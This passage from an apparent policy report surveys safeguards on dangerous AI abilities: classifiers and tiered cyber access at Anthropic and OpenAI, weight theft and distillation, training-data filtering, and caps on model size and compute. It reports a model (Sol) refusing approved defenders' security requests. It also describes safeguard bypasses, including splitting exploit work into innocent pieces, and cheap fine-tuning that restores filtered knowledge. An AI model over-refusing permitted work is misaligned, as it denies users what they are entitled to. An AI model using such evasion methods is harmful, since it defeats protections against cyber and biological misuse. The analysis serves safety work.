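Anthropic also changed what it blocks from one version to the next. Fable 5, released in June, blocked searches for security flaws. Fable 5.1 allows these searches in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but still blocks them in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The distinction is sensible, but it rests on a judgement about customers, which Anthropic revised in under three months.

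OpenAI sorts its customers in a similar way through a programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier gives approved defenders the general models without the system-level screening, and its Red tier gives them models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or developing a chain of exploits:

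| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Switching off the screening barely helped, because Sol still refused. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol, partly to reduce those refusals. Sol's 2% doesn't reflect a lack of ability, since Sol with Blue access did better than the specialised model on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, under the standard limit on turns.

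GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has tighter limits because it is the first OpenAI model whose hacking ability the company rates as Critical. The public version can review code and write patches but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers has broader access, and Daybreak Blue customers will get it next. OpenAI can also adjust the refusals it trained into the model. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it can make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. The limits should also loosen, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) expects the safeguards at launch to cause more friction than the company ultimately intends.

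### Who can loosen a limit

Providers have commercial reasons to loosen their limits. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that addressing such concerns could become the new approach to releases. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often than before. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Together, these reductions would leave about one in six of the original blocks, though the figures are not fully comparable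 because the November one comes from early testing across several products.

A classifier can block fewer requests without protecting less, because a more accurate one makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5, and that the safeguards on 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. But some of the drop in blocks came from allowing requests that Anthropic used to forbid. Outsiders can't easily tell how much, because only the company can see the requests and the settings. DJI also removed its drone geofence through an update, and said openly that it was letting pilots decide where to fly.

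A provider can also weaken a limit by mistake, as OpenAI did with its faulty GPT-4o update.

Governments can also make a provider change its settings. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Here the government made the limit stricter, and the change took effect worldwide at once. That would have been impossible if people had already downloaded the weights.

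Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model. The thief could run it without the classifiers and fine-tune away its refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model. All the layers described above therefore depend on keeping the weights secure.

The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. If the provider capped outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the copy would take about nine days, giving the provider much longer to notice. Such a cap is easier to keep for weights than for most secrets, because the answers customers receive are tiny by comparison. But a busy service sends out many answers, which makes a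 low cap harder to keep, and an intruder could change a cap that is set in software.

Companies publish little about how well they guard their weights. OpenAI says it introduced stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) while it developed Astra. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but it does less against an intruder or employee on the machines that run the model, since those machines normally have to decrypt the weights to use them. This account comes from OpenAI itself, with no outside test of whether the protection would stop a capable spy.

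Someone can also copy much of a model's ability without getting the file, by sending the model large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic says that distillers often do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and that they can then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping people from copying its product, but the safety concern is also real. With Fable 5.1, it blocked one known method, in which distillers edited earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. The classifiers should also help, because a distiller can learn only from the answers a model gives, so if Opus 4.8 answers every hacking question, the distiller gets Opus 4.8's hacking skills.

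### The next model, and other companies' models

Each new model needs its own limits. A probe that Anthropic trained on the internal activity of one network won't generally work on another, and a restriction on one product does nothing to the abilities of the next. *Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2**, a product page from November 2026, shows how soon this can matter:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
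|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known security flaws again | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Simulated cyber scenarios | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

In September Anthropic reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers because of abilities like these. By November, Opus 5.5, a model from the company's general-purpose line, had overtaken it on all three tests. Anthropic restricted these abilities in Opus 5.5 too, by adding safeguards and letting security teams apply for fuller access. But the company had to decide to do this again, as it will for every later model, while the steel stop on a robot keeps working until someone removes it.

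A company's decisions also don't bind its competitors. The June order against Fable 5 followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic tested other models and found that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic argued, soundly, that this showed the bypass was minor. The results also mean that Fable 5's block had never kept this particular help from anyone willing to use another product.

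The most important competitors are open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind closed models. At that lag, people could download a model with a new ability about four months after it first appeared in a hosted one. The lag is an average over general tests, so it may be quite different for a specialised and dangerous skill. Developers can also try to leave such a skill out of an open model.

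A few months can still help if defenders use them well. For example, once someone fixes a security flaw, an attacker with a better model can't exploit it. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's maker Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with successive Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". OpenAI makes the same argument for Daybreak, that defenders should get the strongest tools before attackers do. The argument is weaker for poisons and pathogens, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to them in four months.

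### Repair by update

The provider's power to change its limits is also their main advantage. OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update for every user. Within three weeks of the Amazon report, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The maker of the Therac-25 took seventeen months to announce the recommended turntable sensor. Much of that delay was the company's fault, but even a prompt manufacturer would have had to fit the part at every clinic.

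Quick repair also weakens the argument from copying. Someone who finds a way around a hosted safeguard can post it online for free, just as they can post a modified model. But the posted method stops working for everyone once the provider blocks it, so its value depends on how many people use it before then. Anyone with a good method therefore has a reason to keep it secret, which limits how many people can use it but also makes it harder for the provider to find.

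The new classifier that repaired Fable 5 also blocked more harmless coding requests. It targeted one technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Still, the safeguards on Fable 5.1 held up fairly well when Anthropic paid outsiders to attack them. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known flaws, and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. The testers did better when they split the job into innocent-looking pieces, such as a repair and a test for it, without telling the model what they were for. In four sessions they produced a working attack, but a weaker model had to supply the critical steps. A classifier that judges each conversation separately has trouble with this method, because no single conversation looks harmful. OpenAI says that Astra's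 safeguards handle context from several conversations better than its earlier ones. That may help when all the pieces come from one account, but no provider can see the questions a customer asks another company's model.

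## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

The limits a provider puts around a hosted model all restrict abilities the model already has, so those abilities become available if the provider loosens a setting or a thief copies the weights. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning a dangerous subject at all by removing text about it from the training data, which is called data filtering. Of the software limits, this is the closest to Kletz's principle that what you don't have can't leak, because no prompt can extract knowledge that isn't in the weights.

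Someone with a copy of the weights can still add the knowledge, just as the owner of a chemical plant with a small stock of cyclohexane can order more. How well data filtering holds up therefore depends on how hard it is to teach the model what was left out.

### Filtering by document and by token

Training sets are far too large for people to read, so developers need an automatic filter that uses little computation. O'Brien and colleagues built one with two stages. A program first searched every document for specialist terms related to biological threats, and about 92% contained too few to need another look. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then checked the rest to separate hazardous material from ordinary biology that used the same words. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

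For the main phase of training, O'Brien's group skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the documents, because they preferred losing harmless text to letting hazardous text through. The classifier would also have flagged many harmless documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when it was strict enough to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

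Removing whole documents is a crude way to filter out a subject such as medicine, because an article about water-saving farms may contain one sentence about food poisoning. The filter must either discard the farming information or let some medical information through. Even stray sentences can teach a model something. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally contained a little French, and the model could then produce basic French.

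In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data token by token. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They tried two ways of handling flagged tokens. With masking, the model still reads the token, but training ignores how well the model predicts it. This keeps sentences intact but may let the model pick up something from context. With removal, a blank marker replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

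Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens preserved more ability in biology than filtering documents. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

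They also estimated how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model that was equally bad at medical text. At 1.8 billion weights, it would take about a thirtieth of the computation used to train the model with document filtering, and a 7,000th of that used with token removal. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The 7,000 figure is less certain than it looks. The models they trained spanned only about a hundredfold range of computation, so the figure seems to come from extending a trend line well past the smallest of them.

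Filtering is sensitive to labeling errors. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing far more text than necessary. A large enough model can still learn other subjects from what remains, but its performance drops somewhat on all of them.

### Confining the knowledge to a part that can be deleted

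Shilov and colleagues took a different approach to mislabelled text. They train the model on everything but reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, and delete that part at the end. It works as follows:

1. Text that the classifier confidently assigns to the unwanted subject adjusts only the reserved weights.
2. Text that it confidently assigns to other subjects trains the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
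3. Doubtful text adjusts all the weights.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Some passages on the unwanted subject will end up among the doubtful text. In a filtered data set, the whole model would learn from them, but with this method they mostly change the reserved weights, which already handle that subject. Shilov's group tested the method on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. At any given level of general ability, their model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

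Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model four removable parts, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can include or leave out each part to get several models from one training run. Training five versions this way costs a fifth as much as training five separately filtered models.

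This could solve a problem with selling one set of weights under two sets of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. If the servers for public users ran a copy without the restricted parts, a thief who broke into them would not get the restricted abilities. The provider would have to store the full version elsewhere and guard it.

Deleting part of a model does not always remove much of its knowledge. In a trial with children's stories, Roland's group tried to remove the topic of deadlines this way, but the model still wrote about it as well as an ordinary model that had received 61% of the training. Other stories had presumably taught it most of what it needed. Data filtering did no better, leaving a model that wrote about the topic as well as an ordinary one that had received 65% of the training.

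### Fine-tuning a model that never learned the subject

O'Brien and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether filtering survives tampering. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, and tested them on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original questions, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they had the models judge each option without seeing the others. On this test the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge showed no decline.

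The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning better than the alternatives in all but one comparison.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not improve the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject. The filtered models therefore withstood a kind of fine-tuning that tends to defeat unlearning methods, and an attacker had to supply the missing material.

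O'Brien's group also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to make the subject harder to learn. The false material often raised the models' scores instead, perhaps because even wrong biology made them better at guessing.

These models were weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original questions, and they warn that a different attack might work better than theirs.

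### Handing over the missing text

A user can also put the missing information into the model's input without changing the weights. To test this, O'Brien's group wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question, because filtering out biology does not remove the general skill of finding an answer in a passage.

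Circuit breaking worked better when the prompt contained the answer. Models with that safeguard still answered badly, so circuit breaking and data filtering complement each other. But no combination that O'Brien's group tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the answer in the prompt.

O'Brien's group argue that when a search tool could find the information, the model adds little, because the person could have searched for it themselves. That is fair if the person can understand what they find. But the researchers wrote their questions to be easy for a non-expert who had the summary, so the test doesn't measure how much a filtered model could help someone with a document they can't follow.

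For a hosted model, this weakness can be useful. A provider could filter dangerous biology out of the training data and connect the model to a specialist library only for trusted customers. Cutting off access to the library would then remove most of the ability without changing the weights.

### What it costs to teach a protein model about viruses

The clearest evidence of how much it takes to undo a filter comes from biology models that don't process ordinary language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the others in the chain. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The models are usually open-weight, and at least two developers have left some viral data out of training as a safeguard.

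Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins. The filter worked well before anyone attacked it. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

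The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had withheld, until each predicted hidden amino acids in viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Converting that to money takes three steps:

1. An H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second. Maiwald's group assume that training achieves 34% of this, or 336 trillion. Over an hour that comes to 1.21 exaFLOPs.
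2. Dividing 14 and 24 exaFLOPs by 1.21 gives 11.6 and 19.8 hours.
3. At $4 an hour, the bill is $46 to $79.

Maiwald and colleagues give $47 to $79, and rounding explains the difference. Their range is wide because they measured the largest model only four times during fine-tuning. The same conversion gives these costs for smaller models:

| Weights in the model | Computation for full recovery | Cost |
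|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $46–$79 |

Training the largest model from scratch would cost about $19,000 at the same rates, so someone can restore the filtered ability for less than half a percent of the original price. Even if training used the chips half as efficiently as assumed, the highest estimate for restoring it would be under $160.

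The study may understate how well the filter would work in practice, because the researchers trained for fewer steps than the original models' developers did, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when they stopped. It may also overstate the filter's strength, because the researchers tried only one kind of attack, and others that require fewer resources may exist. They measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, which is not the same as measuring how much the models would help someone cause harm.

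### Training against the subject as well as filtering it

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the removed text as a second layer of defence. They train on filtered data as usual, but after every 50 steps they add one step on some of the removed documents with the goal reversed, so that it makes the model worse at predicting them. They too used medicine as the stand-in for a dangerous subject, and measured how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one:

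| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering with DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

Applying an unlearning method to the filtered model after training raised the number only about one and a half times. DETER had little effect on general ability, though the largest model did slightly worse on biology than with filtering alone.

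Even after a twentyfold improvement, the attack takes only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the number used to train the model. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the attack needs about 0.013 exaFLOPs. At the rates Maiwald's group used, that costs about four cents, compared with a fifth of a cent when the model is protected by filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small. They claim only that DETER makes fine-tuning harder for the subject and sizes they tested.

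### Why the token counts can't be compared

Judging by tokens alone, O'Brien's filter looks about 3,000 times as durable as the one that Glarou and Jaggi used for comparison:

| Safeguard | Weights in the model | Subject | Fine-tuning tokens | Computing cost at the same rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | $0.002 |
| Filtering with DETER (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million | $0.04 |
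| Strict filtering (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Biology | 92 million | $0.46 |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Up to 305 million | About $42 |
| Filtering (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Up to 1.3 billion | $47–$79 |

Most of that difference probably comes from how the researchers ran the tests. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, which can happen before it answers medical questions equally well. When the attack ended, their DETER model still scored lower on medical questions than a model trained with filtering alone. O'Brien's 305 million is the length of the attack the researchers chose to run, and they scored the models on factual questions.

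The tokens also differ, since a token in a protein model is a single amino acid, not a piece of text. Each filter left a different amount of related text in the training data, and a model trained on a lot of biology learns medicine faster. Glarou and Jaggi gave their attacker the settings that recovered the subject fastest, whereas Maiwald's group used the same settings for every model, so a more persistent attacker might do better than the group's figures suggest.

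Ratios within one study are more informative because the researchers held these things constant. In Shilov's experiment, undoing a strict filter took seven times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, and deleting the reserved weights worked as well as the strict filter.

### Larger models

The studies agree that, before any attack, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models is wider in larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion weights, Maiwald's group up to 3 billion and Roland's group up to 5 billion.

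Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to recover the missing knowledge, as a share of the tokens used in pre-training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more. Part of the disagreement may arise because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, as developers normally do, so the share can fall even if the number of fine-tuning tokens doesn't. Maiwald's group trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens.

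In Glarou and Jaggi's results, the trend with model size depends on the unit. From their smallest DETER model to their largest, the number of fine-tuning tokens rose more than fivefold, but as a share of pre-training tokens, they fell from about 0.017% to 0.010%. With filtering alone, the number of fine-tuning tokens fell slightly, but the computation still rose about sevenfold because each token takes nine times as much work in the largest model as in the smallest.

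The price of undoing a filter seems to rise with model size, because an attacker pays for computation. If a model with a trillion weights needed as many tokens as the largest protein model and used all its weights for each one, the bill would be about 330 times higher, or $16,000 to $26,000. This is a guess about a different kind of model at a size nobody has tested. It would be a serious expense for one person, but once one person had paid it, others could copy the altered file.

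Larger models may also need better filters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses or from a few documents supplied by a search tool. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models need more extensive filtering. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The reason is hard to determine because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

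### Data and skill as the real barrier

Defenders of filtering can accept all these computing costs and reply that computing was never the obstacle. O'Brien's group make this argument themselves, saying that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms because anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. But the attacker must also find good text on the missing subject. Researchers spent more than $200,000 creating the harmless stand-in material and questions that O'Brien's group used, and dangerous material may be harder to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues price an attack on O'Brien's model at about $50, but say that this assumes the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

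The reply is right that filtering differs from refusals in an important way, since harmless examples can undo a refusal but nobody has restored a filtered subject with unrelated text in these experiments. An attacker who doesn't have the material can't restore the subject, however many chips they rent.

How much filtering helps depends on the subject. It is barely a barrier for protein models, where Maiwald's group left out the cost of finding data because most of it is public. Unpublished knowledge was never in the training data, so a filter has nothing to remove. Filtering should therefore help most with knowledge that is public but scattered, and takes an expert months to gather and check. The $200,000 benchmark is some evidence of the cost of doing so, though paying experts to write and check a research test is different from collecting existing documents. O'Brien and colleagues say that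 nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection affects the result of fine-tuning.

People can also copy a good collection of the missing material as easily as a model that has been trained on it. O'Brien's group withheld the text their filter removed, and Maiwald's group withheld both their models and their data. Restoring the knowledge may in time require less skill, since researchers are already testing how well AI agents can fine-tune other models.

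Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may need to control access to the models or to the data. Their results partly support controlling data, because the filtered models did not generalize from related viruses to the missing ones. In models with 650 million weights, removing some families of viruses from the training data mainly affected predictions about those families. Restricting a narrow set of data could therefore limit a narrow ability without damaging much else, provided the data were not already public.

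### Abilities that filtering can't separate

Filtering requires separating text that teaches the dangerous ability from text that teaches useful ones. This is difficult when subjects overlap, as medicine and biology do. Rathi and Radford's token filter for medical knowledge slightly reduced performance on biology questions, though not on other sciences. Roland's group describes a harder case, in which some of the knowledge needed to make vaccines is also useful for making biological weapons. Keeping that text in the training data leaves in knowledge useful for weapons, while removing it takes out knowledge needed for vaccines.

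A classifier also sorts texts by subject, but a model may learn things from a text that go beyond its subject. Rathi and Radford note that some text could improve a dangerous ability without mentioning it. Casper and colleagues ask whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved, since language models can sometimes infer general facts from scattered hints. Models learn general skills such as reasoning and planning from almost everything they read, so no filter can remove those skills.

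O'Brien's group found that models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained with it. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which need no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole fields of science has worked better than filtering niche topics within them.

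A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training, even though it might be expected not to recognise them. After a little training in refusing medical questions, Rathi and Radford's models with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary requests. Their models with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

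Cybersecurity is probably the worst fit for leaving knowledge out of training. Casper and colleagues describe offensive and defensive hacking as closely intertwined, and leave open whether filtering can limit one without the other. Roland's group could remove cybersecurity knowledge as a whole from a model, but a customer who wants help securing a network needs that knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI sell these skills to defenders, so both companies have reason to keep them in their models and restrict who can use them.

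## Model size and computing power as limits

Data filtering requires a developer to decide which subjects to leave out, but limiting a model's size or the chips that train and run it does not. These limits are also more physical than a trained refusal, because a file can hold only so much information and a chip can do only so many operations a second, whatever software it runs. They are therefore the obvious candidates for AI's equivalent of the light robot arm.

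### How much the weights can hold

A bit is the amount of information that settles one yes-or-no question. If a university could have opened in any of about 500 years, recording the right one takes about nine bits, since 2⁹ is 512. Bojie Li argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) that better training can't reduce this number, because nobody can work out the year from other facts.

A model stored at eight bits per weight can hold at most eight bits of knowledge per weight, and real models hold much less. To measure how much, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people with random birth dates, universities and employers. They then calculated the fewest bits a model would need to recall these facts as accurately as the trained models did. Models of several designs levelled off at about 2 bits per weight.

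Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The researchers added strings until the total amount stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test on another family of models and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight.

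For a model with 7 billion weights, 3.6 bits each comes to 25.2 billion bits. Dividing by eight gives 3.15 billion bytes, or 3.15 GB. The other figures convert in the same way:

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per weight | Capacity of 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 3.15 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 | 1.75 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random data | 0.78–0.83 | About 0.7 GB |

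These are extrapolations, because the largest model in Morris and colleagues' capacity table had 6.9 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the model in the example.

Even the lowest figure leaves plenty of room for knowledge of a dangerous subject. A 100,000-word technical manual is about 600,000 characters, or 0.6 MB as plain text, which is about a five-thousandth of 3.15 GB and less than a thousandth of 0.7 GB. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that at 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The estimate depends on their guess that those 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of distinct knowledge.

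A small model mostly lacks facts that its training text seldom mentions. In the biography experiments, models stored 2 bits per weight only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold, though marking the useful text with a special token cut the loss to twofold. The rare facts that a small model lacks may or may not be the dangerous ones, and anyone who fine-tunes the model can repeat a rare fact as often as necessary.

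They can also add weights by attaching a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a finished model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a capacity of at least 2 bits per added weight for one pretrained model. At that rate, storing the manual would take 2.4 million extra weights, or about 0.03% of a 7-billion-weight model. Once one person has made an adapter, everyone else can download it.

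### Skills that fit into smaller models

A limit on model size restricts capability less as models gain ability per weight. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) calls this ratio density and finds that it rises over time. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the published rate as a doubling about every 3.3 months, fitted to 29 open models. If that rate continued for a year, a model could have the same ability with one-twelfth as many weights.

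That speed is doubtful. Li illustrates the same trend with a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-weight model from 2023. A tenfold reduction in three years means that density doubles every 11 months, which is much slower. The density researchers also acknowledge that nobody can measure a model's absolute ability accurately, so they measure density only relative to other models.

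Li mainly wanted to estimate the size of closed models from how many facts they know, but he also tested whether newer models store more facts in the same number of weights. He wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as when a little-known museum opened or what a particular computer scientist works on. He then tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and estimated how much scores had risen each month among models of equal size. He did the same with scores that developers had published for well-known tests:

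| Test | What it mainly tests | Gain per month at equal size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning about expert science questions | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.82 points |
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 0.13 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.03 points |

If facts had become as compressible as skills, his test should have shown a gain of about 1.29 points a month, but the gain he found was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Larger models did score higher on factual knowledge, by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size.

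The evidence on skills is weaker than the evidence on facts. The GPQA figure comes from only 30 models, and developers may have trained for a test they knew customers would look at. Refusals could also hide some gain in factual knowledge, because Li counted a refusal as a wrong answer and newer models may refuse more often. He found a large effect of this kind in two of Anthropic's closed models. The newer one scored 21.5 points lower and refused far more of the obscure questions.

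DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes the same split between skills and facts in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The smaller version of the V4 model, Flash, has 284 billion weights. With maximum reasoning effort, it beat Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion weights, on coding and mathematics. But it did much worse on knowledge than the larger version, Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek attributes this to the difference in size.

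A cap on size would therefore limit broad factual knowledge fairly well but skill at reasoning or programming poorly. But facts are also the easiest thing for a search tool to supply. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested could answer questions about a subject missing from their training data when given the relevant passage.

### What a fixed amount of computation buys

A chip's maximum speed is a firm limit, as is the size of a file. The protein-model study in the previous section assumed that an Nvidia H100 does 336 trillion useful operations a second. Training DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024, took about 250 billion operations per token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed assumed in the protein-model study, one H100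 would need about 350 years to do that many.

Fewer chips therefore mean a longer wait or a smaller training run. But developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Effective compute takes account of this:

effective compute = operations × efficiency

If efficiency triples every year, a fixed number of operations provides 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much effective compute after three years. To hold effective compute constant, a regulator would have to cut the permitted number of operations by two-thirds every year. The weight of a 4 kg robot arm would not change over the same period.

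Threefold a year is a rounded figure, and the estimates behind it are very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. An earlier study of image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), gives a doubling time of 8.95 months, with an interval of 3.55 to 25.4. These differences become large over three years:

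| Estimate | Doubling time | Gain in one year | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, slowest | 14.3 months | 1.8× | 6× |
| Language models, central | 8.4 months | 2.7× | 20× |
| Language models, fastest | 4.5 months | 6.3× | 256× |
| Image recognition, slowest | 25.4 months | 1.4× | 2.7× |
| Image recognition, central | 8.95 months | 2.5× | 16× |
| Image recognition, fastest | 3.55 months | 10× | 1,100× |

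A regulator who planned for a 27-fold gain in language models could be too lax by a factor of nine or too strict by a factor of almost five. The language-model estimates also cover only pre-training, so they leave out further gains from tools and scaffolds.

DeepSeek-V3 is an example of a software design that reduces the computation a model needs. It is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts of which only a few work on each token, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. Meta's Llama 3.1, released earlier in 2024, uses all 405 billion of its weights on every token and takes about ten times as many operations to train on each one. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 scored higher on most measures, including general knowledge (87.1 to 84.4) and mathematics (61.6 to 49.0). The comparison gives little evidence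 about which technique helped most, because the two models also had different training data. The design saves computation partly by using more memory, so a cap on operations alone would encourage developers to build models like this.

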